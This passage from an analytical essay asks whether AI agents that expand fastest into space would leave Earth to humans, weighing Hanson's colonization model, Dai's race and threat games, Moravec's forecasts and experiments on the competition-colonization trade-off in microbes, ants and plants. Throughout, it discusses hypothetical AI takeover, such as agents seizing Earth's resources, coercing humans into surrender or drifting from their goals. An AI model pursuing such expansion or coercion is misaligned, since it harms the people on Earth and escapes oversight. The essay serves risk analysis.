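| Running several oases together brings little advantage | One owner can run many sites and share software among them |
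| No central power can control distant colonists | States and companies can still control who launches what |
| Colonists differ enough, for enough generations, for selection to work | A few companies make the leading AI systems, and no agent has colonized anything in space |

The assumption about distance matters most. In the earlier example, one seed in 65,536 survives a flight of 16 light years. An invader that needed 100 seeds to arrive would have to launch about 6.5 million, the whole output of 100 colonies after 20 years of growth each. But an AI agent that wanted a power station in Texas could start from the next county, and even a force from the Moon would lose few of its machines on the way.

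Humans also don't resemble the colonists who stay behind in Hanson's model, who come from the same population as those who leave and have the same technology. The closest match in the solar system would be copies of an expansionist agent that remained here after other copies had left. If defence did take fewer resources than conquest, that would help those copies keep whatever they held by then, which might include most of Earth.

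Hanson describes two further dangers for a settled region. The first is that long-range weapons might destroy an oasis with little effort, even though they couldn't capture it. Destroying Earth would not help an agent that wanted its resources, but it would suit one that feared a rival. The second is that colonists who have fallen behind would put more into fighting than those at the front. So if racing makes the leaders poor conquerors, the agents nearest to Earth may be better at conquest.

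Hanson expects that while growth and innovation around Earth stay fast, the richer and more advanced inhabitants there will be able to overrun any early colony they dislike. During that period, the strongest agents around Earth would also control the frontier, so the two regions would not be divided between different agents.

### Whether the frontier sorts agents by their goals

The expected division depends on expansionist agents moving to the frontier while bounded ones stay home. In Hanson's model, however, selection favors speed, so a goal puts a colonist at a disadvantage only if it slows the colonist down.

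In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi asks when competition would push the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A strong advantage for defence could prevent this. A group that cared about something other than growth could expand as fast as its rivals, then turn to what it wanted once nobody could take its territory. Assadi traces this argument to the researcher Carl Shulman in 2012.

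The argument depends on the delayed goal barely slowing a seed down. A seed already has to carry designs for factories and rockets, maps of the sky and the software to run everything, so a few more instructions about what to do after the race would add almost nothing to its load. Suppose two fleets cross the 100,000 light years of the galaxy. If one is slower by one part in a thousand, it finishes 100 light years behind and finds the stars there occupied. If it is slower by one part in a trillion, it finishes less than a million kilometres behind, or about two and a half times the distance to the Moon, and luck in avoiding dust would affect the result more.

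An agent that races outward might therefore want endless growth, or it might want to build something for people once it has secured the space. Observers could not tell which from its speed, and its departure would not show them what any copies left on Earth intended to do. Humans could also send out AI agents to expand on their behalf, rather than stay at home and depend on defence, provided they could trust those agents to keep the bargain after a very long race.

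That trust is the weak point, because the agents' goals must stay the same during the trip. Assadi thinks AI systems might manage this better than human societies do, since they can correct copying errors and restore an earlier version of themselves if their goals drift. But Assadi also describes digital minds that compete with each other and gradually lose every goal that doesn't help them compete. If one launch from home could reach most of the galaxy directly, there would be few generations and selection would have little chance to act. Hanson assumes that seeds have to stop often and multiply, which would mean many more generations.

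When the race ends, everyone must also be able to defend what they have taken, and Assadi thinks it is unclear whether advanced technology will favour defence. A possible precedent is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where hunter-gatherers kept their way of life partly because farmers could not reach them. That protection weakened as outsiders' boats improved.

### What a race would use up

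If colonists can win more territory by spending more on speed, they will use up resources that they could otherwise have kept. In a talk, the researcher Joe Carlsmith listed this kind of race and arms races as forms of competition that leave every participant worse off, according to notes by Schaeffer (2025). Hanson's title suggests a great deal of waste, but neither of his papers estimates what share of all resources the race would consume.

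Strategy-stealing is the idea that a group can keep its share of the future by copying whatever its rivals do. In a 2026 online discussion, *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, the computer engineer Wei Dai objects that copying keeps that share safe only if the total is fixed, and that a race to colonize can shrink the total.

Dai gives a simple model with two galaxies. Two players each own half of the first one and compete for the second. Each burns some amount of what it owns, and the second galaxy goes to them in proportion to what they burned. If player A burns *a* and player B burns *b*, A ends up with

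*(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)*

A gains from burning more as long as each extra unit burned wins more than one unit of the new galaxy. The same is true of B, so two equal players each burn 0.25. They split the new galaxy evenly and finish with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to split it without racing, they would have had 1 each.

In the same calculation, the share of the first galaxy wasted as fuel rises from 50 percent with two equal players to 90 percent with ten. Expansionist agents in this model therefore have a reason to want settled resources as fuel. In the solar system that fuel would include Earth, so the margin premise would be harder to satisfy if many agents were racing for the frontier than if there were only one.

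Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates about AI takeover appeared earlier, doubted in the same discussion that burning more resources would help much. He thinks colonists could send a huge number of probes at close to the maximum speed for a very small fraction of their resources, though he called this a best guess that he hadn't looked into seriously. Physics partly supports his doubt, because raising a probe from 99 to 99.9 percent of the speed of light takes about three and a half times as much energy and makes it less than 1 percent faster. But over 100,000 light years the faster probe arrives about 900 years earlier, which would decide who gets the star if the first to land keeps it. Dai also suggested that colonists could spend the extra resources on more ships instead of faster ones.

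Dai's other example concerns threats. Two players take turns deciding whether to press a button. A player who presses it has a 60 percent chance of winning, and otherwise both lose everything. If neither presses it, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. Both value their own victory at 3. B values nothing else, while A also values B's victory at 2.

A moves first and can press, pass or surrender. If A passes, B will press, because a 60 percent chance of 3 is worth 1.8 and waiting is worth only 1.5. Passing is therefore worth 1.2 to A, pressing is worth 1.8, and surrendering at once is worth 2, so A surrenders without a fight. Holders can lose through caution in this way even when a fight would be fairly even. People who would rather accept an AI agent's terms than risk ruining Earth in a war would be in A's position, especially if the agent had copies elsewhere.

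### How many doublings the frontier holds

An agent that keeps growing by a fixed percentage uses up even a vast frontier surprisingly soon. Going from today's energy use of 20 terawatts to all the sunlight that reaches Earth takes about 13 doublings. Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so reaching the Sun's entire output takes about 31 more, or about 44 in total.

Waste heat becomes a problem on Earth long before that. The extra 1,200 terawatts that would warm the planet by about 0.6°C before feedbacks is only about six doublings away. It comes to roughly 2.4 watts per square metre of the surface, about 60 percent of the heating from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Feedbacks such as extra water vapour might raise the warming to nearly 2°C.

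| Time per doubling | Waste heat reaches 2.4 watts per square metre | Energy use reaches the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 70 years (growth of 1 percent a year) | 420 years | about 3,100 years |
| 15 years | 90 years | 660 years |
| 1 year | 6 years | 44 years |
| 2 weeks | 12 weeks | 20 months |

The 15-year row uses Hanson's figure for how often the world economy has doubled since the Industrial Revolution. The last row uses his estimate, based on the statistics of earlier changes, of how fast the economy might grow after another change as large as farming or industry. Physical construction may never go that fast. At 1 percent a year the frontier would last about 3,200 years, which most people today would happily accept. But an expansionist agent has no reason to grow that slowly if it can grow faster.

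Heat pushes growth outward, as the case for leaving Earth suggests, but it would harm humans before it stopped machines. Ten doublings would warm Earth by about 10°C even without feedbacks, which would ruin farming across much of the world. Computer chips commonly run at 60°C or more, so data centres with good cooling could keep working. An agent that expanded on Earth until heat made further growth there a bad investment could leave the planet in a terrible state for whoever stayed.

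Most of the frontier is also used up in the last few doublings. Five doublings before all of the Sun's light is in use, 97 percent of it is still free. If use doubles every year, the solar system could still look almost empty to humans five years before it fills.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, describes the same pattern in a plan that Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg published in 2013. They proposed taking Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, with each new batch powering the next round of mining. Collecting the material would take 31 years, with 99 percent of it coming in the last four. The post estimates that a full swarm would take 20 to 60 years, based mostly on an unpublished version of their model.

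One reader thought this was far too slow. A colony of a billion kilograms that doubled every month would grow about a hundred-trillionfold and match Mercury's mass in about four years, though the reader didn't account for how it would get rid of heat. Another reader objected that almost none of the necessary machines exist, and compared today's space industry to a medieval blacksmith beside a modern battery factory. Both could be right, since growth could be this fast once it began, even if it couldn't begin for a long time.

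Rapid growth also favours whoever starts first. By the post's estimate, a rival that began four years late would have to invest about 80 times as much to catch up, so the frontier may have only one owner by the time it is full. Preemption also wouldn't protect everyone's sunlight in space, because an agent can put its collectors closer to the Sun and shade the ones behind. According to the post, this would cause a race inward that ends only where collectors can't withstand the heat. People on Earth would be behind all of these collectors and could be shaded by them.

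### Beyond the Sun

Reaching other stars would not keep the doublings going. Colonists can't travel faster than light, so the space they reach is at most a sphere whose radius grows at a steady rate and whose volume grows with the cube of time. Cubic growth is fast at first but eventually falls below any fixed percentage rate. A thousand years after departure, the sphere's volume grows by about 0.3 percent a year, much more slowly than today's world economy, and takes another 260 years to double. Once the sphere is wider than the thickness of the galaxy's disc, the number of stars within reach grows even more slowly, because there are few stars above and below the disc.

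There are roughly 15,000 stars within 100 light years of the Sun, enough for an economy to double only about 14 more times. If it doubled every year, it would need all of those stars within 14 years, but colonists travelling at half the speed of light would take 200 years to reach the farthest.

Agents near Earth would gain little from the distant frontier. Whoever first reaches a star 100 light years away holds it, and nothing produced there can reach the Sun in less than a century. For agents in the solar system, the frontier closes when they have used up the solar system's resources, even if other colonists are still finding empty stars. The duration premise therefore fails for any agent here that keeps growing at a fixed rate. In the earlier example of dividing capital, an agent came back for Earth when it had more capital than good places to invest it, which would take at most 44 doublings.

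### What Moravec expected at the end of the frontier

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought law would move growth off Earth, without any biological trade-off. In his 1993 forecast, companies run entirely by robots face high taxes on large or dangerous industrial plants on Earth. They must also do huge research projects to please jaded human customers, and they do this research in space, starting with a small colony on an asteroid. People who want to grow beyond human limits can leave too, but they must give up their legal standing as humans, including the right to live on Earth. In return, they receive enough money to set up a home in space.

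Humans on Earth would keep control by writing laws directly into the companies' software, and law-abiding companies would together suppress any that broke them. Moravec expected these laws to lose their force far from Earth. Space divisions whose parent companies had failed would go on redesigning themselves with no voters to direct them. He called such machines, along with the humans who had left, "Exes".

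In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, Moravec called an abandoned research division "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". He expected such machines to turn all the local materials into more machines before long and to use all the available sunlight. He didn't expect much war among them, because fighting wastes energy and a third party could eat the pieces.

That sort of deterrence works between neighbours who can hurt each other. Moravec wrote that Exes who failed to keep up would probably become food for the others, and that the same might routinely happen to humans who stayed too long on Earth before joining them. He suggested that the companies' duty to suppress outlaws could grow into a defence of Earth itself.

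The waste-heat limit makes Earth harder to defend. If Earth stopped after six doublings to avoid overheating while the Exes went on to use the whole Sun, the Exes would have 2³⁸ (about 275 billion) times as much power. No defence that ran on Earth's own energy could match that. Earth's companies would need space divisions that grew as fast as the Exes, and Moravec himself says such divisions may drift away from human law.

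Moravec's earlier essay *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) describes competition when little frontier is left. As the machines expand, undeveloped territory makes up less and less of what they hold, and success depends on making better use of matter that somebody already has. Moravec calculated that the solar system's roughly 10⁵⁶ atoms could hold 10³⁶ simulated people, if every hundred atoms stored one bit and each person, with surroundings, took 10¹⁸ bits. Today's population would reach that number after only about 87 doublings.

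In such an economy Earth's rock would be valuable for its atoms alone, and supporting humans would tie up a lot of them. Moravec estimated that a human mind needs about 10¹⁵ bits, and that adding a simulated body and surroundings raises this to 10¹⁸. A human who wanted a simulated body would need a thousand times as much storage as the mind alone, and would compete for it with AIs that need no body.

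When Moravec presented these ideas at a NASA workshop, he described a deal in which the machines would take all of Earth's raw materials, including people's bodies, and give humans a simulated world in exchange. He argued that humans there would have to strip away their senses to compete, and that what was left would no longer be human. As an alternative, he suggested that pockets of humans might survive among the machines.

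Others at the workshop questioned whether practically immortal machines would still want to compete. If they did not, they would be bounded agents, and the end of the frontier would matter much less to humans.

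## Experiments and field studies of the trade-off in organisms

The models of forests and of space colonists either assume that fast expanders are poor competitors or show what follows if they aren't. Biologists can test this assumption by measuring how well the same organisms spread and compete. No organism is a good stand-in for an AI agent, but the measurements show what kinds of limits produce the trade-off and how some species avoid it.

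### Thirteen species in bottles

Many tests of the trade-off compare how far plants' seeds travel, but colonization also requires a seed that lands in an empty patch to grow and fill it. Cadotte, Mai and colleagues (2006), in *On Testing the Competition-Colonization Trade-Off in a Multispecies Assemblage*, measured the whole process in 11 kinds of protozoa (single-celled organisms) and two kinds of rotifers (microscopic animals).

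The researchers joined five bottles in a ring with thin tubes, put 25 to 60 individuals of one species into the first bottle, and sampled all five every week. The two fastest species reached every bottle within a week, while the slowest took more than five weeks on average. To measure competition, they ran three trials for each of the 78 possible pairs of species, keeping the two species together in a jar for eight weeks. A species ranked high if it usually survived to the end and its rivals often didn't.

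The best colonizers tended to be the worst competitors. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.74, where −1 means one ranking is the exact reverse of the other and 0 means they are unrelated. The species came from ponds, other laboratories and a supply company and had lived apart for at least 1,000 generations, so they had not recently adapted to one another. Cadotte and colleagues infer that the trade-off comes from lasting limits, probably on energy. The good colonizers seemed to swim faster and for longer, while the good competitors needed less food or used it more thoroughly.

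The AI argument needs the more specific claim that fast expanders are bad at taking what others hold. Cadotte and colleagues also reported the two parts of the competitive ranking separately. Colonizing ability had a correlation of −0.86 with surviving beside a rival but only −0.38 with driving rivals extinct, and with 13 species a correlation that weak could easily be chance. So the fast colonizers were clearly worse at surviving beside rivals, but the evidence that they were also worse at eliminating them is much weaker. Both species also entered each jar together, so the experiment did not test whether a species could take a jar from an established occupant.

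There were also exceptions to the overall pattern. *Paramecium aurelia*, a slipper-shaped protozoan, tied for fourth-fastest colonizer and was also the fourth-best competitor. An ecologist explaining a whole community can treat this as scatter around a trend. But a single AI agent that was well above average at both colonizing and competing could matter more than a dozen that followed the trend.

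### A trade-off made by dilution

Finding a trade-off doesn't prove that it lets species coexist. In *Competition-colonization dynamics in experimental bacterial metacommunities*, Livingston, Matias and colleagues created the trade-off themselves to test whether it does. They used two strains of *Pseudomonas* bacteria, one of which always eliminated the other when they shared a small container, or well. A plastic plate with 96 wells served as a landscape of 96 patches, and each strain started in half of them.

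Every day the researchers prepared a mixture that matched the two strains' numbers on the plate, diluted it, and put a little into each well of a fresh plate. The more they diluted a strain, the fewer wells it reached, so they could make the stronger competitor as poor a colonizer as they liked. They ran 42 plates for up to ten transfers each.

The weaker competitor soon disappeared when the trade-off was absent or weak, and the stronger one died out when the trade-off was very strong. Both strains persisted most often when the trade-off was intermediate. Even so, one strain disappeared in half of the cases where the researchers' model predicted coexistence. The researchers attribute this partly to unplanned variation in colonization from one transfer to the next.

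In a second experiment, they cut both strains' colonization by 70 or 90 percent, as if habitat destruction had left the patches further apart. A made-up example shows why an equal cut can reverse the result. Suppose cells land at random, and a plate full of the competitor sends an average of four cells to each new well, while a plate full of the colonizer sends 20. The competitor ends up in 98 percent of wells, and the colonizer can't survive on the rest. After a 70 percent cut, the averages are 1.2 and 6, and the competitor holds about 31 percent of wells and the colonizer about 67 percent. After a 90 percent cut, the averages are 0.4 and 2, so the competitor can't replace itself and only the colonizer survives. The real plates followed the same pattern. The 70 percent cut helped both strains persist and the 90 percent cut eliminated the competitor, though both effects took several transfers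 to appear.

Livingston and colleagues describe their experiment as an implementation of the theory rather than a test of what causes the trade-off. It shows that the mathematics holds for living organisms when someone imposes the right rates. A government could try something similar with AI agents, for example by limiting how many new sites the strongest ones may open each year. But the researchers controlled every transfer, and the bacteria had no way to resist. Slowing the stronger strain also lowered total output, because that strain grew to about nine times the density of the weaker one.

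### Bacteria that divide up a dish

In bacteria, part of the trade-off has a known physical cause. Many swim with flagella, long tails that rotate like propellers and take a lot of protein to build. *Shaping of microbial phenotypes by trade-offs* reports that when food is scarce, *E. coli* puts a significant share of its protein into flagella to search for more, which slows its growth. Mutants that make no flagella outgrow their parents in the laboratory.

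Sebastian Gude and colleagues tested how this affects competition, as described in *The role of motility in species coexistence*, from the Dutch research institute AMOLF. They put mixtures of a fast-growing strain and a fast-moving one into a dish of soft gel with fresh nutrients. The fast movers spread outward and took most of the outer gel, while the fast growers took over the area where both had started. Each strain then blocked the other's way. Whichever strain was rare at the start increased its share, so the researchers reasoned that neither would disappear if the cycle repeated in one new patch after another. They also tested five pairs of wild strains, each pair from a single host animal, and found clear signs of the same effect in three.

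This looks much like the division that some people expect between AI agents and humans, and it arose without any strain holding back. But Pince, Gude and colleagues report in *The motility can drive spatial exclusion and promote coexistence in bacterial populations* that coexistence breaks down if the starting area is as large as the habitat or if nutrients become available evenly everywhere. The faster-moving strain needs unoccupied space that it can reach first. In their simulations, a strain that both grew and moved faster eliminated the other.

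*Ecological succession and the competition-colonization trade-off in microbial communities* describes another experiment, with two species of bacteria in a chip of tiny connected chambers. *E. coli* arrived first, as a weed would, while *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* spread more slowly but competed better. They could coexist in the chambers but not in well-mixed liquid. Clumps of cells also gave whichever species arrived first an advantage, much as preemption does in the models.

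A trade-off might also come from behaviour. Many bacteria move more or less depending on how crowded they are, and *Nonlinear competition avoidance favors coexistence in microbial populations* (2026) explores mathematically whether this could have the same effect as a trade-off between competing and colonizing. An AI agent that avoided crowded markets might also leave room for weaker agents. But it would have a reason to avoid those markets only while crowding lowered its returns, so this is a case of the margin premise.

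### Evolution at the edge of a range

Hanson's space colonists become faster because the slow ones fall behind. Fronhofer and Altermatt (2015), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks during experimental range expansions*, observed this process in *Tetrahymena*, a protozoan that divides every four to five hours. They connected two vials with a tube, filled one with the organisms, and opened the tube for four hours. The organisms that crossed became the new front, and after they had time to multiply, they were connected to another empty vial. The researchers repeated this 12 times over 24 days in six separate populations, and kept control populations that could not disperse.

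By the end, the share of individuals at the front that crossed in four hours had risen from under 1 percent to about 20 percent. Individuals at the front swam 30 percent faster than at the start, while those in the control populations swam 60 percent slower. After two days in identical conditions, those from the front were only 8 percent faster than at the start, and the controls only 12 percent slower. So about a quarter of the extra speed at the front was inherited, and the rest came from conditions there.

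It is less clear whether the front populations became worse competitors. Fronhofer and Altermatt measured how each population grew on bacteria and fitted a model of feeding to the results. With the same amount of food, the front populations seemed to grow more slowly, mainly because they were worse at finding and eating it. Yet they also became denser. The researchers suggest that less efficient feeding left more bacteria alive to reproduce, which could support more *Tetrahymena*.

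That is evidence for a loss of feeding ability, but the researchers did not make front and control populations compete in the same vial. A denser population of poor feeders might compete better than its feeding suggests. The design also stopped anything from moving back toward the start, whereas people worry that an AI agent will return for Earth. *Experimental Evolution in Tetrahymena* mentions a later experiment by the same researchers in which environmental gradients changed how the expansion unfolded, so the details probably depend on the setting.

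Jennifer Williams, Bruce Kendall and Jonathan Levine later ran a similar test with thale cress, a small weed, which spread along rows of pots for six generations. They let the plants evolve in some rows and prevented evolution in others by replacing each generation with randomly chosen types. The evolving plants spread 11 percent further where the habitat was continuous and 200 percent further where the gaps were largest. If the same held for machines that varied and passed on their differences, the long gaps between stars would select very strongly for speed.

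Cane toads show the same thing outdoors. People brought them to Queensland in 1935 to eat beetles in sugar cane, and the toads have been spreading across northern Australia since. Ben Phillips and colleagues reported in 2006 that the invasion front had sped up from about 10 kilometres a year to more than 50. Toads with longer legs moved further and reached a study site near Darwin first, and toads at the front had longer legs than those in older populations.

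Some of the toads at the front develop arthritis of the spine because they move so fast, but this isn't evidence that they lose contests with other toads. They also didn't need to win many contests to do damage, because they are poisonous, and lizards, snakes and small marsupials die when they try to eat them. A fast expander can therefore do great harm to residents without wanting or taking anything they have.

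### Seeds in a Welsh grassland

Annual plants ought to be a good example of the trade-off between many small seeds and fewer large ones. *Seed mass and the competition/colonization trade-off* (Turnbull, 1999) tested seven annual species in a limestone grassland in South Wales by sowing equal numbers of seeds from each species, thinly in some plots and densely in others. Most seedlings in a thinly sown plot have no rival close by, but in a densely sown plot several seeds land on the same spot, and the species with the heaviest seed should win it.

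The three species with the largest seeds made up 49 percent of the plants in thinly sown plots and 83 percent in densely sown ones. In the untouched grassland, plants with small seeds probably get many of their places because few large seeds arrive. But the small-seeded species persisted even in the densely sown plots, where they had lost most of that advantage. Plants were also up to five times as likely as expected to have a neighbour of their own species. Turnbull suggests that small-seeded species may be the better competitors in a limited set of spots, in which case the trade-off is not the only reason they survive.

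Levine and Rees (2002), in *Coexistence and Relative Abundance in Annual Plant Assemblages*, asked whether the trade-off alone could explain coexistence at its measured strength. A species whose seeds weigh a tenth as much makes about ten times as many. In the competition data they used, a plant's effect on its neighbours rises with its seed weight to the power of 0.62, so a small-seeded plant has about 0.24 times the effect of a large-seeded one, and ten small-seeded plants together have about 2.4 times the effect. The 0.62 comes from short experiments with longer-lived plants, so Levine and Rees also tried weaker and stronger competition.

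In 1,000 simulations for each combination of values, no two species coexisted stably. Plants with the smallest, largest or medium-sized seeds took over, depending on the values. Spreading the plants over 10,000 patches made no difference with realistic competition. When Levine and Rees let the heavier seed win every contest, as in Tilman's model, several species survived together. But the plants with the largest seeds were then the most common, whereas in the real communities they are usually rare. When Levine and Rees instead gave the patches different growing conditions, about seven species survived on average, and the small-seeded ones were the most common, as in nature.

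A plant that loses most individual contests can still push out a stronger one by producing far more offspring. AI agents can copy themselves easily, so many agents, each weaker than an established company, might still take its customers. The first premise could then be false of the agents as a group even if it were true of each one.

Results for other plants are mixed. Cadotte and colleagues mention a study of 15 species in the daisy family with wind-blown seeds, in which the trade-off did not appear, and list several other field studies that also failed to find it. They object that such studies measure how seeds travel rather than how plants colonize. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the trade-off exists in those plants.

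### Four ants on one kind of tree

On the savannah of Laikipia in Kenya, four species of ant compete for the same kind of acacia tree. The ants nest inside its swollen thorns, drink its nectar and drive away animals that eat its leaves. In *Short-term dynamics of an acacia ant community in Laikipia, Kenya*, Palmer, Young and colleagues established which species beats which by staging fights and following 1,773 tagged trees for six months. Yet all four species live within the same small plots.

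Maureen Stanton, Todd Palmer and Truman Young tested whether colonization explains this. They created empty trees and damaged trees with new shoots, then recorded which ants moved in and how. An ant colony can send workers over from a tree next door, or a young queen can fly in and start a colony alone. When two queens choose the same thorn, they fight. University of Calgary Kananaskis Field Stations' *Ecology Connections* (2003) summarizes the results:

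| Species | Rank at taking occupied trees | Workers moving into empty mature trees next door | Rank of queens in fights over a thorn |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Crematogaster sjostedti* | 1 | slightly more often than expected | no queens found fighting |
| *Crematogaster mimosae* | 2 | more often than expected | 3 |
| *Crematogaster nigriceps* | 3 | much more often than expected | 2 |
| *Tetraponera penzigi* | 4 | least often | 1 |

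This is good evidence for a trade-off, but "colonizing" involves two abilities, founding new colonies and expanding into neighboring trees. *T. penzigi*, the weakest species at taking trees, has the queens that are best at founding colonies but hardly ever expands into neighboring trees, while *C. nigriceps* is good at both. Similarly, being good at opening a second site beside its first, with spare staff and parts nearby, wouldn't make an AI company good at starting on an asteroid with nothing.

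The weakest ant, *T. penzigi*, defends its tree by destroying the glands that make nectar. Palmer, Young and Stanton (2002), in *Burning bridges*, found that only half as many workers of a stronger species moved onto saplings where *T. penzigi* had done this. Holders of other resources could also deter takeover by making those resources less attractive, but they would bear the loss themselves, as this ant goes without nectar.

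Biologists still don't know what keeps one species from being good at both competing and colonizing. The stronger species have large colonies, which can send more workers into a fight. Multiple egg-laying queens could have explained the size of these colonies, but *Polygyny does not explain the superior competitive ability* rules this out. Until biologists know what causes the trade-off, they can't say how easily a new species could avoid it.

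The big-headed ant, which people have accidentally spread around the tropics, has avoided the trade-off. It reached the Laikipia acacias and has wiped out native ants across large areas, where the balance among the four native species did not protect them. It doesn't defend the trees, and elephants now break several times as many of them where it has taken over.

### How the Argentine ant does both

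Ants also face a version of the trade-off when they compete for scraps of food. The species that find food first usually lose it to others that arrive later in greater force. Around the 1990s, the ecologist David Holway set out baits in riverside woodland in northern California, where the Argentine ant was replacing the native species. The seven native ants he studied showed this trade-off, but the Argentine ant both found baits quickly and drove other ants off them.

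Argentine ant workers are small and often lose one-to-one fights against native ants, but their colonies win by sending so many of them. Most ants attack members of their own species from other nests, and so lose workers and land along every border. Where people have introduced the Argentine ant, nests over huge areas accept each other's workers. One such network runs along about 6,000 kilometres of southern Europe's coast. When Holway and colleagues paired nests in the laboratory, the pairs that fought gathered less food and grew less than those that tolerated each other.

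The Argentine ant still faces a limit, because a worker searching for food can't also be defending a bait. It escapes the consequences by having more workers. Suppose every native colony has 1,000 workers. One kind sends out 700 as scouts and keeps 300 for fighting, and another does the reverse. The first is the better colonizer and the second the better competitor. A newcomer with 1,500 workers can send out 750 scouts and keep 750 fighters, which beats the first kind at scouting and the second at fighting. Just over 1,400 workers, or 40 percent more than a native colony has, would be enough to do this.

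Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong pointed out in 1986 that differences between individuals' budgets can hide a trade-off within each budget. A household with a fixed income has less to spend on a car if it buys a more expensive house, but across a town, people with expensive houses tend to have expensive cars because some people are much richer than others. Similarly, the AI agent with the most rockets may also have the most to spend on a contest for land. The trade-off therefore protects agents that hold land only from agents whose budgets are not much larger than their own.

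The Argentine ant spreads slowly on its own because its queens don't fly to new sites. An infested area grows by a few hundred metres a year at most, but people carry the ants much further in soil, plants and cargo. An expansionist agent might likewise need no special skill at reaching new places if it could buy space on somebody else's rockets or in their data centres.

The Argentine ant is more limited in other places. In dry parts of California, it holds land near streams and irrigated gardens, and native ants keep much of the rest. In its native South America, its colonies are smaller, fight one another and live among many other ant species. AI agents that fought one another as hard as they fought humans would also have less capacity to take settled resources. But the ants stopped fighting among themselves abroad, and someone would have to keep the agents from doing the same.

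### What would show the trade-off in AI agents

Experiments can separate causes that occur together in nature. Livingston and colleagues could change only the colonization rate, and Fronhofer and Altermatt could run the same expansion six times. But their organisms lived in simple containers they could not leave, with only one or two kinds of competition. Field studies include the drought, elephants and uneven soil that shape real communities, but it is often hard to tell which of these lets the species coexist.

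Field studies also have the problem that they measure only the species that survived competition. In Tilman's model, when speed and strength are unrelated in a large pool of species, only a handful can persist, and among those few, the faster a species is, the weaker it is. A biologist who measured only the survivors would find a perfect trade-off, even though no limit on their bodies had produced it. Real communities are less tidy, but the ones that still have many species to study are those that no species like the Argentine ant has reached. Cadotte and colleagues' experiment avoids more of this problem because its species came from different places and had never had to survive competition with one another.

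AI agents are new and have not gone through that filter, and they lack the limits that produce the trade-off in organisms, such as the protein in a flagellum or the food in a seed. Researchers would therefore have to show the first premise for AI agents themselves. They could give different agents the same budget, measure how fast each opens new sites and how well it takes business from an established rival, and then repeat the test with unequal budgets. If the two abilities were negatively correlated when budgets were equal but not when they were unequal, that would mean established agents were safe only from rivals with budgets similar to their own.

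The test would also have to compare agents of different designs. *Competition–colonisation trade‐offs are found among but not within wind‐dispersed Pinus species* reports a marked trade-off among six pine species but none among trees of the same species. Copies of a single AI model are more like trees of one species than like six different species. A trade-off between two companies' agents would therefore not mean that either company's fastest-expanding copies were worse than its other copies at taking resources that others hold.

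## Firms entering new markets and peoples moving to frontiers

Unlike grasses and protozoa, companies and human groups can plan, trade and make agreements. If the ability to choose were enough to make fast expanders move to a frontier and stay there, we should see this in the history of markets and migration.

### Quick entrants and efficient incumbents

Some industries show a trade-off like the one in the forest. In 1980, the organizational researchers Jack Brittain and John Freeman used ecologists' terms to describe American semiconductor makers. Some firms quickly started making each new product, such as a new kind of transistor, while they had few rivals and buyers would pay a high price. Others came later and succeeded by producing large volumes at low cost. Once a product became standard and its price fell, the efficient producers took over, and the quick firms needed a new product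 to move to.

This division reflects a real limit, because a factory that makes one chip very cheaply is hard to convert to making another. But a company can change from a quick entrant into an efficient incumbent. Intel's founders left Fairchild Semiconductor in 1968 to make memory chips, which were then a new product, and by the early 1990s Intel was the largest chip maker in the world.

In 1985 the sociologist Glenn Carroll proposed a different division, which he called resource partitioning. Suppose a city has four general newspapers, each leaning towards a different group of readers. If three close, the survivor tries to please everyone and suits people with unusual interests less well. That leaves room for specialist papers, such as one in a minority language. Carroll studied newspapers in seven American urban areas and found that specialists were less likely to close when a few general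 papers dominated the market.

Dutch daily newspapers from 1968 to 1994 followed a similar pattern. *Resource distributions and market partitioning* (Boone, Carroll and van Witteloostuijn, 2002) reports that general papers became most concentrated in provinces where readers were alike in age, religion, politics and education. Specialist papers did well in these concentrated markets, as long as the readers were not all the same. Similarly, small specialty breweries in the United States multiplied while a few giants came to dominate the beer market. *Why the microbrewery movement?* (Carroll and Swaminathan, 2000) attributes the rise of the small breweries partly to the many drinkers who wanted beer from a small, traditional brewer and wouldn't accept an imitation from a large one.

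This kind of coexistence seems fairly robust, but the large firms get the middle of the market and the small ones serve the edges. People who expect AI agents to leave Earth alone imagine the reverse, with humans keeping the centre. If resource partitioning applied to AI, humans would be more like the small brewers, selling things that buyers want specifically from a person, and could do so only while buyers had money and still cared who made the product.

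### What happens to pioneers

Being first in a new market helps less than people often assume. Earlier surveys had suggested that pioneers keep about 30 percent of their markets, but those surveys left out firms that had closed, and 52 percent of the businesses in one database called themselves pioneers. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, instead searched books and articles, many of them written while each market was forming, to find out who had really sold the product first. For 36 kinds of product, they compared this pioneer with the early leader, the firm that had the largest share when sales began to grow quickly:

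| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| No longer sold under the original brand | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. For example, Chux started selling disposable nappies in 1950, but Procter & Gamble, which launched Pampers in 1961, ended up leading the market. The pioneers' average market share was 10 percent when failed pioneers were counted as having no share, and 19 percent among survivors.

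The comparison probably makes waiting look better than it is, because early leaders are successful by definition and the table omits late entrants that failed. Golder and Tellis also measured market share, not profit, so some of the failed pioneers may have made good money before they left.

The results still don't fit the expected division well, because companies that were strong in settled markets also took over new ones. Procter & Gamble was already a large soap company when it entered the nappy market, and IBM was already the leading maker of large computers when it entered personal computers in 1981, six years after the pioneer. An AI agent with plenty of capital could do the same without arriving first.

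*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* finds that pioneers did worst where later technology was much better than what they had started with. AI is improving quickly, but the first agents in a market may be less likely to lose it to newer ones than this finding suggests. Their owners can often replace the underlying model and keep the agents' customers, whereas a pioneer with an old factory has to pay for a new one.

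### Growing in a small market, then taking a large one

The best-known example of firms using a new market to prepare for an attack on an old one comes from the computer disk drive industry. Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School told its history in *Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993) and later books. In the late 1970s, mainframe makers bought drives with 14-inch disks and wanted at least 300 megabytes of storage. New companies began selling 8-inch drives that held only 10 to 40 megabytes. These were useless in mainframes but small enough for the minicomputers that other firms had started to make.

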